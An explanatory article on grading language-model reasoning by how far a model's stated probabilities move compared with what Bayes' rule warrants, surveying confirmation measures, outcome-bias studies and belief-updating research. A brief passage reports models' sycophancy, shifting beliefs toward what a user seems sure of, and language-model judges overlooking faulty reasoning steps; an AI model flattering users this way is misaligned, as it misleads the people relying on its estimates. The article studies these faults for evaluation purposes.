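# Grading AI reasoning by how well it follows the evidence

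## Good reasoning, right answers and luck

Grading AI reasoning means scoring how an AI system, usually a large language model, gets from evidence to a conclusion. Many tests check only the conclusion, which may be enough for a sum or computer code. This works less well when the evidence leaves room for doubt, because good reasoning can then lead to a wrong answer and bad reasoning to a right one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) gives missed medical diagnoses as an example of how people with plenty of true evidence can still draw a mistaken conclusion. The entry surveys confirmation theory, the part of philosophy of science concerned with how evidence supports a hypothesis. That theory suggests another way to grade a system, by comparing how far its belief moved with how far the evidence warranted moving it.

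A medical test provides a simple example of the problem. In a group of patients, one in ten has a disease. The test comes out positive for 90% of those who are ill and 20% of those who are healthy. A patient from this group who tests positive has a one in three chance of being ill. Out of 1,000 such patients, 100 are ill, and 90 of them test positive. The other 900 are healthy, and 180 of them test positive too, so 90 of the 270 positive results come from ill people.

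Suppose three language models each give the patient a 0.10 probability of being ill, and then receive the test result. Model A moves to 0.33, which is correct. Model B moves to 0.90, and Model C moves only to 0.12.

Here, a language model's "belief" is the probability it gives when asked. Typical prompts, such as those in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), describe a patient and request the probability of some condition, as one number between 0 and 1 for "No" and another for "Yes". Graders can ask once before giving the model a test result and once after, then grade the change in belief. Whether these numbers show what a model really believes is an open question. They also differ from the probability a model assigns to its next word, a distinction made in the subtitle of *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*.

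### Bayes' rule in odds form

Philosophers call numbers like 0.10 and 0.33 degrees of belief, or credences. They run from 0, for something certainly false, to 1, for something certainly true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* presents a simplified account that ties credences to betting. On this account, someone with a credence of 0.10 that the patient is ill would find $10 an acceptable price for a bet that pays $100 if the patient is ill. The credence before a piece of evidence arrives is the prior, and the credence afterwards is the posterior. All three models have the same prior but different posteriors.

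The standard rule for updating credences on evidence is called conditionalization. Before the test, there are four possibilities, with these credences: ill and positive (0.09), ill and negative (0.01), healthy and positive (0.18), and healthy and negative (0.72). A positive result rules out both negative possibilities, so their credences drop to zero. It gives no reason to favour one of the remaining two over the other, so their credences keep the same ratio and are scaled up to add to 1. The credence in being ill and positive rises from 0.09 to 1/3, and the credence in being healthy and positive rises from 0.18 to 2/3.

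Bayes' rule does the same job in a single multiplication, provided that odds take the place of probabilities. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a prior of 0.10 means odds of 0.10/0.90, or 1 to 9. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. For the positive test, that is 0.90/0.20, or 4.5. In medical terms, the test has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives the ratio as sensitivity divided by one minus specificity. Multiplying the prior odds of 1/9 by 4.5 gives odds of 1/2, which is a probability of 1/3.

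The strength of a test result as evidence depends only on the ratio of its rates among the sick and the healthy. *Introduction to Bayes' rule odds form* gives the example of a test that comes out positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, which is exactly as strong as one with rates of 60% and 20%. A test that caught only 45% of the sick, with false alarms in 10% of the healthy, would still justify raising the patient's probability of being sick from 0.10 to 1/3. A negative result on the original test has a ratio of 0.10/0.80, or 1/8, and would lower that probability from 0.10 to 1/73.

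The rule also works in reverse. Dividing a model's posterior odds by its prior odds gives the implied likelihood ratio, which measures how much weight the model gave the evidence. For model A this is 4.5. For model B it is 81, which would be right for a test that caught 90% of the ill and gave false alarms in about 1% of the healthy instead of 20%. For model C it is about 1.2, close to the ratio of 1 for irrelevant evidence.

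Model B may have confused the probability of illness given a positive test with the probability of a positive test given illness, which is also 0.90. The two are easy to confuse, but they can differ greatly. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 57% of the Americans who died in 2000 were 75 or older, while an American of that age had about an 8% chance of dying that year.

### Outcome luck

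Suppose the patient turns out to be ill. A common way to score a probability against an event is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

| Model | Posterior | Implied likelihood ratio | Brier score if the patient is ill | Brier score if the patient is healthy |
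|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| B | 0.90 | 81 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| C | 0.12 | 1.2 | 0.77 | 0.01 |

Model B gets a nearly perfect score for an update that was far too large. If the patient were healthy, the best score would go to model C, which all but ignored the test. Model A, the only one that used the evidence correctly, therefore never comes first on any single patient. It does come first on average, with a mean score of 0.22 over all 270 patients with a positive test, against 0.27 for model C and 0.54 for model B. Statisticians want this long-run behaviour from what they call a proper scoring rule.

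Outcome luck is the part of a score that depends on how an uncertain event turned out. Suppose model A gives two patients with the same positive test a 1/3 chance of being ill, and one is ill and the other healthy. It scores 0.44 on the ill patient and 0.11 on the healthy one. The whole difference is luck, because the reasoning was the same in both cases.

Moral philosophers have long argued about a related issue, resultant luck, which is luck in how things turn out. It is one of four kinds of luck that Thomas Nagel identified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) describes two equally careful drivers, one of whom kills a dog that runs into the road. Most people are reluctant to blame that driver more than the other. Yet they blame a murderer more than a would-be murderer whose victim tripped just as the bullet arrived, though the shooter had no control over that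 either.

### People grade thinking by its results

Psychologists have measured how much a decision's outcome affects judgments of the thinking behind it. The classic study is *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988). In its five experiments, participants judged decisions knowing both the result and everything relevant that the decision maker had known. If their ratings still shifted with the result, they showed outcome bias.

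One of their cases concerned a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation itself. His physician decided to go ahead. Twenty students rated the quality of the thinking behind the decision on a scale from −3 to 3. The average was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven matched pairs of cases, the gap averaged 0.70. The experimenters later asked eight of the students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but their ratings still showed the bias toward decisions that turned out well.

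Readers of a medical story may suspect that the doctor knew more than the story includes. Baron and Hershey avoided this problem by using gambles on a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from −30 to 30, a man who turned down a sure $200 for an 80% chance of $300 received an average rating of 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The gamble's outcome affected ratings even when the man declined it. A man who took the sure $200 averaged 15.1 if he would have lost the gamble and 9.3 if he would have won.

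The last of the five experiments comes closest to the case of models A and B, because in it the luckier person is the worse reasoner. In it, 111 students in a class on thinking and decision-making each imagined a fellow student choosing, for both of them, which of two decks to draw a card from. Each would get $20 if the card was red. One deck had 26 red cards and 26 black ones, and the other was a "mystery deck" whose mix of colors was unknown. In one version, the fellow student draws from the mystery deck first, puts the card back, and then switches to the ordinary deck. Switching is a mistake if the first card was red, because that is evidence that the mystery deck has more red cards than black, but it is sensible if the first card was black. A student who loses both draws has therefore responded to the evidence better than one who wins both. Yet the subjects tended to prefer the winner.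 After two wins, 13 became more willing to let that student choose for them and 1 became less willing; after two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 less.

The cause of this bias is less clear. Baron and Hershey tested the idea that a bad result draws attention to the arguments against a decision, as when a death during surgery makes people give more weight to the risk of death. They found signs of this effect in ratings of physicians' decisions about surgery but not in ratings of patients' decisions, and concluded that it explains at most part of the bias.

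The effect has held up. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. The decision's average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Unlike the students of 1988, most participants said that the outcome *should* count. Only 44 said that it should not, and they still rated the decision higher when it succeeded. The claim that outcomes sway people is therefore well supported, but the further claim that people break their own rule when this happens fits only a minority of the larger sample.

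Baron and Hershey themselves say that outcomes should sometimes count. A judge who does not know what the decision maker knew can fairly treat a disaster as a sign of bad thinking, at least at first. A run of similar cases can also show that the assumed probabilities were wrong. If 200 of the 270 patients with a positive test turned out to be ill, the 10% prior or the test's error rates would probably have been wrong, and so would model A's estimate of one third. The objection to grading by outcome is therefore strongest when the grader already knows the prior and the likelihood ratio, as in the disease case. For most questions that people ask language models, the grader probably does not know them.

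### Three ways to grade

The established way to grade forecasts is to collect a probability, wait for the outcome and compare the two. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) lists the Brier score among the usual measures, and Prophet Arena, the forecasting benchmark presented in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), also uses it. Scoring the probability keeps information that a yes/no answer would lose. As *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out, forecasts of 0.55 and 0.95 give the same yes/no prediction with very different confidence. Much of the method's appeal is that the grader needs no opinion about how the model should have reasoned. However, there must be enough settled questions for luck to average out.

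A grader can instead read the model's working and judge it step by step. If model B wrote that the test catches 90% of the ill and that the patient is therefore 90% likely to be ill, the grader can mark that inference wrong whether or not the patient turns out to be ill. Researchers call training or grading on these steps process supervision, and training or grading on the final answer alone outcome supervision. The grader is often another language model, which can reintroduce something very like outcome bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" among such judges' biases, meaning that they ignore logical errors in the steps and look only at whether the final result is correct.

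Grading by the change of belief compares the change in the model's belief with the reference update, which is the change the evidence warrants. In the disease case, the reference update is from 0.10 to 1/3. Graders don't need to know what happened to the patient or see the model's written working. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) contains a version for medicine that works without explicit numbers. On its five-point scale, a model scores 1 if it fails to revise its diagnoses when important evidence appears or revises them in the wrong direction, and 2 if it recognizes that the evidence is relevant but substantially overreacts to it or underweights it. Models B and C would both score 2, for opposite faults. The rubric leaves this item blank when all the information arrives at once, because there is no change to grade.

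Grading the change in a probability also separates a bad update from a bad starting point. *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, from December 2023, gave a language model and 553 clinicians the same five cases. In the pneumonia case, the reference probability was 25–42% before the test and 46–65% after a positive result. The model's median answers were 72% and 95%, and the clinicians' were 80% and 95%. Their final answers were equally bad, but the clinicians started further off and overreacted less to the result. The clinicians' medians imply a likelihood ratio of about 4.75, compared with about 7.4 for the model and about 2.6 for the reference figures.

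Model C's fault, moving too little, is also common. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports it for every model tested. Sycophancy, the tendency to go along with what a user thinks, can hide this fault. *BASIL* (2025) compares models' posteriors with those Bayes' rule prescribes, with and without pressure toward sycophancy. Where a model had moved too little and sycophancy then pushed its belief further up, its error shrank in all but one of the comparisons. *BASIL* attributes the improvement to accident, not better reasoning. If model C's belief rose from 0.12 to 0.30 because its user sounded sure that the patient was ill, the change would look almost as good as model A's.

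## How philosophers measure the support evidence gives

When a positive test raises a patient's probability of illness from 0.10 to 1/3, the probability rises by 0.23 and more than triples, and the odds grow by a factor of 4.5. All three numbers are correct, but which of two changes counts as bigger can depend on which number is used. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about which of them, if any, expresses how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. They call a formula for that strength a confirmation measure.

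### Firm and firmer

Part of the trouble is that the word "confirm" is ambiguous, as the philosopher Rudolf Carnap noted in the second edition of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1962). It can mean "making firm", so that the hypothesis is highly probable, or "making firmer", so that it is more probable than before. Carnap thought the word more often suggested "making firmer".

These senses give different answers in the disease test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a version of "making firm" in which evidence confirms a hypothesis if it leaves the hypothesis with a probability above 1/2. A positive result leaves the patient with a 2/3 chance of being healthy, and a negative result leaves a 72/73 chance, so both results confirm that the patient is healthy. If confirming means making firmer, the positive result supports illness and the negative result supports health, as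 one would expect.

Robyn Dawes, a psychologist, objected to a similar pattern in expert testimony. A forensic psychiatrist may treat a child's report of abuse as evidence that the father is guilty, but also treat a child's failure to report abuse as evidence of guilt, on the theory that violence frightened the child into denial. If guilt was already probable, its probability can stay above 1/2 after either answer, but the two answers cannot both raise it. The prior probability is an average of the probabilities after each answer, weighted by how likely each answer is, so if one answer raises the probability of guilt, the other must lower it.

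Most Bayesians, the philosophers who represent degrees of belief as probabilities, now use "confirmation" to mean "making firmer". The other sense still matters for decisions, because a patient choosing a treatment needs to know that the chance of illness is 1/3 and may not care what it was before the evidence came in. Someone judging a change of belief also needs that earlier probability, and the confirmation measures in this section all concern the change.

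### Four measures

In the formulas below, H is the hypothesis and E is the evidence. P(H) is the prior, P(H|E) is the posterior, and ln is the natural logarithm.

d = P(H|E) − P(H)

r = ln[P(H|E) / P(H)]

l = ln[P(E|H) / P(E|not-H)]

Z = d / (1 − P(H)) when E supports H, and d / P(H) when E counts against H

*Unfolding the Grammar of Bayesian Confirmation* (Festa and Cevolani, 2017) credits the difference d to Carnap and the ratio inside r to John Maynard Keynes, who introduced it in 1921. Peter Milne later defended r as the "one true measure". The statistician I. J. Good favoured l, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is the amount Bayes' rule adds to the logarithm of the odds.

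Z is the newest of the four measures to find defenders. Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez proposed it in *On Bayesian Measures of Evidential Support* (2007). They found only one earlier appearance, in a 1958 paper by Nicholas Rescher, who stated the formula but preferred a different one. Z measures how far evidence moves a probability, as a fraction of the distance to certainty if the probability rises or to zero if it falls. The positive test raises the patient's probability by 0.233 out of a possible 0.90, so Z is 0.259. A negative test would lower the probability from 0.10 to 1/73, which is 86% of the way to zero, so Z would be −0.86.

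All four measures are positive when the evidence raises the probability of H, zero when it makes no difference, and negative when it lowers it. They differ in how much support they assign to the same evidence. The table compares two patients who have different priors but the same positive test result, which has a likelihood ratio of 4.5.

| | Prior 0.10 | Prior 0.50 | Patient for whom the test gives more support |
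|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 0.333 | 0.818 | |
| d | 0.233 | 0.318 | Prior 0.50 |
| r | 1.204 | 0.492 | Prior 0.10 |
| l | 1.504 | 1.504 | Neither |
| Z | 0.259 | 0.636 | Prior 0.50 |

Even d and Z, which agree here, diverge for a third patient with a prior of 0.90. The test raises that patient's probability to 0.976. The probability had little room to rise, so d drops to 0.076, but Z climbs to 0.759 because the increase covers about three quarters of the distance from 0.90 to 1.

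These disagreements are about order, so changing the units cannot remove them. Crupi and colleagues constructed four pairs of evidence and hypothesis that eight measures from the literature rank in eight different ways. But when the hypothesis and the prior stay the same, d, r, l and Z all assign more support to whichever evidence leaves the higher posterior. Because models A and B both started at 0.10, we can say that B treated the positive test as stronger evidence than A did without choosing among these four measures. The choice matters when we compare updates from different priors, which any test made of many questions will involve.

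### Arguments that depend on the measure

Branden Fitelson's 1999 paper *The Plurality of Bayesian Measures of Confirmation* showed that the validity of each of seven well-known arguments about evidence depends on which measure of support is used. He called this the problem of measure sensitivity.

One of these arguments concerns irrelevant additions to a hypothesis. For example, the hypothesis that the patient is ill *and* that a coin tossed in the next room landed heads has a prior of 0.05, and the positive test raises its probability to 1/6. So the test supports the combined hypothesis, although it has nothing to do with the coin. By the same reasoning, evidence for quantum mechanics supports quantum mechanics combined with any unrelated claim, and critics of Bayesian confirmation theory such as Clark Glymour have raised this as an objection to the theory. John Earman replied that the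 result is harmless as long as the hypothesis with the addition gets less support than the hypothesis without it.

Whether Earman's reply works depends on the measure. Adding the coin lowers d from 0.233 to 0.117, Z from 0.259 to 0.123, and l from 1.504 to 1.335. It leaves r at 1.204, because the coin halves both the prior and the posterior, so the reply fails for anyone who measures support with r. A defender of r can answer that the tie is correct. "Ill" and "ill, and the coin landed heads" both make a positive test 90% likely, and by the law of likelihood, evidence supports two hypotheses equally when both make it equally probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a theorem that, under two mild background assumptions, only r and measures that rank cases the same way obey this law.

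Fitelson's examples left open the possibility of avoiding measure sensitivity by using d, which kept all of his arguments valid. Brössel ruled this out in *The Problem of Measure Sensitivity Redux* (2013). He took four standard arguments, worked out what each requires of a measure, and checked nine measures against those requirements. The results for the four measures discussed here follow.

| Requirement | d | r | l | Z |
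|---|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant addition reduces the support | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| An irrelevant addition also softens the blow when evidence counts against the hypothesis | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| For one hypothesis, evidence that leaves a higher posterior gives more support | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proof gets the highest score and refutation the lowest | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Of two hypotheses left almost equally probable, the more informative one gets more support | Yes | Yes | No | No |

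The third requirement comes from the paradox of the ravens. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", and a white shoe seems to support the second statement, so it should also support the first. Bayesians usually answer that it does, but far less than a black raven does. The last requirement comes from Franz Huber, who argued that a measure that meets it and some other conditions will lead an inquirer to the most informative true theory. He counted a hypothesis as more informative the less probable it was before the evidence.

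No measure in the table passes every row, and Brössel proved that none can, because the last two rows contradict each other. Suppose a die lands on 2. This proves both that it landed on 2 and that it landed on an even number. The two hypotheses must tie if proof always gets the highest score, but "it landed on 2" must score higher if the more informative hypothesis gets more support. So anyone who wants a single measure has to give up at least one of the four arguments. According to Brössel, d and l preserve the most of them.

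### The case for a single measure

Crupi and colleagues based their case for Z on the old idea that confirmation should extend deductive logic. In logic, premises either prove a conclusion, refute it, or do neither, and a measure of support should represent the degrees between proof and refutation. Inconclusive evidence should therefore never score higher than a proof.

Their paper uses a die to show that d breaks this rule. Learning that the die landed on 2 proves that it did not land on 1, but d gives this proof a score of only 1/6, since the conclusion already had a probability of 5/6. Learning only that the die landed on 1 or 2 raises the probability of a 1 from 1/6 to 1/2, and d scores that at 1/3, twice as high as the proof. The measure r also scores the proof lower, at 0.18 compared with 1.10. Z and l both score the proof higher, with Z giving 1 and 0.4, and l giving infinity and 1.61.

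Crupi and colleagues repaired seven measures that broke the rule, including d and a version of r, by dividing each by the score it gives to a proof, or to a refutation when the evidence counts against the hypothesis. All seven became the same formula, Z.

That result does not favour Z over l, because l already gives proof its highest score. To separate the two, Crupi and colleagues turned to symmetry conditions, which state how the score should change when someone negates the evidence or the hypothesis, or swaps them. Ellery Eells and Fitelson had earlier tested such conditions on a deck of cards. Learning that a card is a jack proves that it is a face card. Learning that it is a face card makes a jack more likely but leaves a 2/3 chance of a queen or king. The first inference is stronger, yet r gives both 1.47. Another condition requires evidence to count against "not-H" as much as it supports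 H. On r, the positive test supports illness by 1.204 but counts against health by only 0.300, whereas d, l and Z each give two scores of equal size. These objections have convinced most specialists that r does not adequately measure how much firmer evidence makes a hypothesis.

The condition that l fails is subtler. "The card is an ace" and "the card is a face card" refute each other equally, and Crupi and colleagues argue that near-refutation should also be equal in both directions. Suppose one device reports whether a card is an ace and another reports whether it is a face card, each right 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, a report of "ace" counts against a report of "face card" by 0.78 on l, while a report of "face card" counts against a report of "ace" by 0.69. Z gives 0.47 in both directions. Crupi and colleagues see no reason for any difference, since the two reports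 are just "almost" incompatible. Their argument is consistent, but it is weaker than the one about jacks. Few people are likely to have a firm intuition about whether the two values on l should be equal, and someone who never thought confirmation should work like deductive logic has little reason to give up l over it.

Another argument for l concerns independent evidence. Suppose the patient takes a second test with the same error rates, and errors unrelated to the first test's, and it also comes back positive. The probability of illness rises from 0.10 to 1/3 after the first result and to 9/13, or about 0.69, after the second. Each result scores 1.504 on l, for a total of 3.008. The first and second results score 0.233 and 0.359 on d, 1.204 and 0.731 on r, and 0.259 and 0.538 on Z. The two tests are equally good, but the later result scores higher on d and Z and lower on r, and reversing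 the order of the tests would swap their scores.

According to another theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only measures that depend on the likelihood ratio alone have this property. If the scores of successive pieces of evidence must also add up to the score for all of them together, the measure has to be l. The measures d and r also meet this second requirement. For d, the scores of 0.233 and 0.359 add up to the total rise of 0.592. Z does not meet it as it stands, because its two scores add up to 0.797, but both results together score 0.658. Rescaling Z can fix this only if all the evidence points the same way.

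Someone who prefers d can reply that the second test did change the patient's probability more than the first. If support means the size of that change, it depends on the starting probability. The argument from independent tests persuades only people who already think of support as the strength of the evidence, separate from the prior belief.

Vassend (2014), in *Confirmation Measures and Sensitivity*, used the theory of measurement to arrive at l. Most of the debate deals only with rankings, which need only an ordinal scale. On an interval scale, differences also have meaning, as they do for temperature in degrees Celsius, where the step from 10 to 20 equals the step from 20 to 30. Vassend showed that if a confirmation measure must be at least an interval measure, the conditions that follow leave l as the only good candidate. A formula that John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed in 1952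 always gives the same ranking as l, but it squeezes the scores into the range from −1 to 1. One positive test scores 0.64 on it and two score 0.91, so the second test appears to add much less. Subtracting or averaging scores over many questions, as a grader would, requires an interval scale, which is a reason to prefer l.

Vassend came to a less absolute view in his doctoral dissertation, *Foundations of Bayesian Instrumentalism* (2017), where he argued that the rational choice of confirmation measure depends partly on a person's goals.

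### Aircraft, gliders and pluralism

José Zalabardo's 2009 defence of l relied on intuitions about cases, including one he borrowed from George Schlesinger. In that case, engineers believe that a type of aircraft has a one in a billion chance of crashing on any flight, until an inspection finds a flaw that raises the chance to 1 in 100. Soldiers about to land gliders behind enemy lines have a 26% chance of dying, which bad weather raises to 27%. Zalabardo and Schlesinger both think that the inspection supports a crash far more than the weather supports a death. On d, both score about 0.01, with the weather very slightly higher. On l, the inspection scores 16.1 and the weather 0.05. Zalabardo rejected d for this reason. He then rejected r by appealing to a further condition, that if two hypotheses predict their evidence equally well, more support should go to the hypothesis whose evidence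 would be more surprising if that hypothesis were false.

These two steps conflict. Roche, in *Confirmation, increase in probability, and the likelihood ratio measure*, describes two cases from David Glass and Mark McCartney, who also favor l. In one, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 38 raises a hypothesis's probability from 2/3 to 0.987. In the other, evidence with a ratio of 28.5 raises it from 0.10 to 0.76. Under Zalabardo's condition, as under l, the first hypothesis gets more support. But the aircraft case seemed convincing because the probability had grown so many times over, and by that standard the second hypothesis should get much more support. Glass and McCartney responded by weakening the condition so that it no longer applies to such pairs. This removes the conflict without explaining why relative growth should count in the aircraft case and not here.

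Roche had already replied to Zalabardo directly, in *Confirmation, increase in probability, and partial discrimination*. In one of his cases, evidence raises the probability of one hypothesis from 0.0099 to 0.99 and of another from 0.0001 to 0.01. Each becomes 100 times as probable, so they tie on r. On d, the first scores 0.98 and the second 0.01. This may seem much more accurate, since the evidence has made the first hypothesis nearly certain and left the second very unlikely. Zalabardo could hardly object to that ranking, because the likelihood ratios, 9,901 and 101, put the hypotheses in the same order. Roche concluded that the aircraft example had not ruled out d, though he did not think his own case proved d right.

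Roche argues that the two sides are measuring different things. He takes d and r to measure how much the evidence increases the probability of a hypothesis, and the likelihood ratio to measure how well the evidence discriminates between the hypothesis and its negation. In a later article, *Is there a place in Bayesian confirmation theory for the Reverse Matthew Effect?*, he identifies five ways in which evidence can bear on a hypothesis, including the partial entailment that defenders of Z have in mind.

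This position, pluralism, has support from prominent philosophers. Alan Hájek and James Joyce think that the various measures may capture distinct and complementary notions of support. Carnap wrote that scientists had repeatedly fought "vehement but futile" controversies because they used one word for several concepts, and his own distinction between firm and firmer had ended one such confusion. Others, such as Colin Howson, have drawn a more pessimistic conclusion and doubt that a quantitative theory of confirmation has much of a future.

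Brössel finds pluralism attractive but thinks its supporters still have to show that a good account of scientific reasoning needs at least two of the measures, and to give a criterion for rejecting the rest. Medical testing, at least, has a use for two. A laboratory describing its test needs a number that stays the same from patient to patient, which l provides. A doctor who wants to know how far a result should change the outlook for one particular patient needs d. Neither number can replace the other, so having several measures is less worrying than it first appears, provided that whoever uses one says what it is for.

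### Which measure fits people's judgments

Psychologists have also asked which of these formulas comes closest to how people judge evidence. In an experiment by Tentori and three colleagues, urn A held 30 black balls and 10 white ones, and urn B held 15 black and 25 white. For each of the 26 participants, the experimenters secretly picked one of the urns at random. The participant saw ten balls drawn from it without replacement, and after each draw rated how much that ball supported, or counted against, the hypothesis that the urn was A, and did the same for B. The experimenters could calculate the exact prior and posterior probabilities at every step, so they could work out the score each measure would give each draw.

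The original analysis favoured a likelihood-ratio measure over several others, including d. Crupi and colleagues then tested Z and eight other measures on the same data. For each measure, they correlated its ten scores with each participant's ten ratings, then averaged the correlations across all 26 participants.

| Predictor | Average correlation, urn A | Average correlation, urn B |
|---|---|---|
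| Z | 0.756 | 0.775 |
| Likelihood ratio (Kemeny and Oppenheim's form) | 0.740 | 0.754 |
| Probability ratio | 0.619 | 0.557 |
| d | 0.573 | 0.589 |
| Posterior alone | 0.488 | 0.508 |

Z clearly did better than d and the probability ratio. Its lead over the likelihood ratio was much smaller. It predicted the ratings better for 18 of the 26 participants, but the difference in average correlation was not statistically reliable for urn A and only borderline for urn B. The design made Z and the likelihood ratio hard to tell apart. When the prior is 0.50, as it was before the first draw, Z gives exactly the same score as Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure (1/3 for a black ball, for example), so only the later draws could separate them.

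A correlation depends on the spacing of the scores as well as their order, so the likelihood ratio might have done better or worse in its logarithmic form, l. With one type of task and 26 people, the experiment supports both Z and the likelihood ratio over d, but gives little support for Z over the likelihood ratio.

The posterior, in the bottom row of the table, predicted participants' ratings worse than every measure tested. It would have predicted them best if participants had confused how strongly a ball supported an urn with how probable that urn now was. Crupi and colleagues concluded that the participants had kept the two apart, even though untrained people often depart from Bayes' rule when they judge probabilities. They suggest only that ratings of support follow a pattern that the formula for Z describes fairly well, not that anyone works out Z in their head.

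## Scoring an update against what the evidence warrants

A confirmation measure can be calculated from any probabilities, sensible or not. For model B's 0.10 and 0.90, the formula for l gives 4.39, which describes how strong B took the positive test to be. To fault B, a grader has to compare that number with the test's actual strength.

The proposed grade measures a model's error as the logarithm of its implied likelihood ratio minus the logarithm of the reference likelihood ratio. For the positive test, the reference logarithm is ln 4.5, or 1.50. Model A's implied logarithm is also 1.50, so its error is zero. Model B's is 4.39, an error of +2.89, and model C's is 0.20, an error of −1.30. When the evidence supports the hypothesis, a positive error means the model moved too far and a negative error means it moved too little. These meanings reverse when the evidence counts against the hypothesis.

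### A good update from a bad start

Suppose two more models assess the same patient. Model D gives a 0.50 chance of illness before the test and 0.82 after it. Model E gives 0.30 before and 1/3 after.

| Model | Prior | Posterior | Log of implied ratio | Error in update | Error in prior | Error in final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.33 | 1.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.90 | 4.39 | +2.89 | 0 | +2.89 |
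| C | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.20 | −1.30 | 0 | −1.30 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.82 | 1.50 | 0 | +2.20 | +2.20 |
| E | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.15 | −1.35 | +1.35 | 0 |

Errors are measured in log-odds, so the error in the prior and the error in the update add up to the error in the final answer. Model D earns full marks for its update, because this test should move an even chance to 0.82, but its final answer is badly wrong. Model E gets the right answer only because it started too high and then barely moved, and the two errors cancel.

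A patient might fairly object to using the update grade alone, since it ties D with A. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, gave language models sequences of flips from biased coins and found that their departures from Bayes' rule came mainly from bad priors, not from bad updates. Such models could do well on the update grade and still give wrong answers. A grader who knows the correct prior, as in the disease case, can grade that too. For many questions, though, nobody knows what the prior should have been, so a bad prior goes unpenalized.

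The measures d, r and Z do not separate the two errors as cleanly. The test warrants a rise of 0.233 for a patient with a 0.10 prior, and D's probability rose by 0.318, so a grader who compared those two figures would penalise a perfect update. Recalculating the warranted rise from D's own prior would fix this, but the penalty for a given mistake would still depend on the prior. Treating the test's ratio as 81 instead of 4.5 makes the final probability 0.57 too high from a prior of 0.10, 0.17 too high from 0.50, and only 0.02 too high from 0.90, whereas the error on l is 2.89 in all three cases.

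The drawback of using l is that small differences in probability near 0 and 1 change it a lot. A model that rounds to whole percentages may give "1%" for anything between 0.5% and 1.5%, a range of 1.1 in log-odds, or almost three quarters of the strength of the positive test. At exactly 0 or 1, the grade no longer works. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), which measures how far single sentences move models' probabilities, notes that after a stated prior of 100% there is no way to tell whether supporting information had any effect.

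### Neglecting the prior or misreading the evidence

Psychologists used a similar grade in the 1960s. They drew poker chips from bags and asked people which bag the chips had come from. Benjamin (2019), in *Errors in probabilistic reasoning and judgment biases*, describes their main measure, the "accuracy ratio", which divides a person's log posterior odds by the correct log posterior odds. In a hypothetical example from the psychologist Ward Edwards, one urn is 70% red and 30% blue, and the other is the reverse. Twelve chips are drawn from one of them, eight red and four blue. The probability that they came from the mostly red urn is 97%, but most people guess 70% or 80%. Those guesses have accuracy ratios of about 0.25 and 0.41.

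When the two bags are not equally likely to begin with, the accuracy ratio mixes up two faults, misreading the evidence and misusing the prior, and the implied likelihood ratio can do the same. Model B may have greatly overestimated the test's reliability, or it may have ignored the 10% base rate and repeated the test's 90% sensitivity. Either error would move its probability from 0.10 to 0.90 and give the same implied ratio of 81.

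Asking about patients with other priors would show which explanation is right. From a prior of 0.50, a model that overrates the test would give 0.99, while one that ignores the prior would give 0.90 again. The model that ignores the prior would also give 0.90 from a prior of 0.90, which implies a ratio of 1, as if the test were worthless.

Economists make this comparison with a regression that goes back to Grether (1980), in *Bayes Rule as a Descriptive Model*. In its simplest form, the equation is:

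ln(posterior odds) = a × ln(prior odds) + b × ln(likelihood ratio)

Fitting it to many answers gives two slopes, a and b, which Bayes' rule requires to be 1. If a is below 1, the reasoner gives the prior too little weight, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. The reasoner gives the evidence too little weight if b is below 1 and too much if b is above 1. A model that always repeated the test's sensitivity would have an a of 0.

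Grether's experiments confirmed that people underuse the prior, at least when they are inexperienced or have no financial motivation. Benjamin pooled 147 problems from 14 papers in which the prior was even, so that only b, the weight on the evidence, mattered. The average b was 0.20, or 0.38 in experiments that paid people for accuracy. Yet *Belief Bias Identification* (2024) reports an experiment with an a of 0.68 and a b of 2.20. Those weights would put our patient's chance of illness at 0.86, not far from model B's estimate. These slopes depend heavily on the task, so a grader should hesitate to treat them as fixed traits of a person or a model.

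In most laboratory studies the experimenter tells people the prior, but *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) asked people to report their own, which brings measurement error into the regression. Random error in the reported priors tends to pull the coefficient a towards zero, which looks just like base-rate neglect. The paper corrects for this by using the actual prior, which the experimenter knew, as a statistical check on the reported one. Someone grading a language model on an open question has no known prior to check against, and would do better to ask for the prior several times in different words and average the answers.

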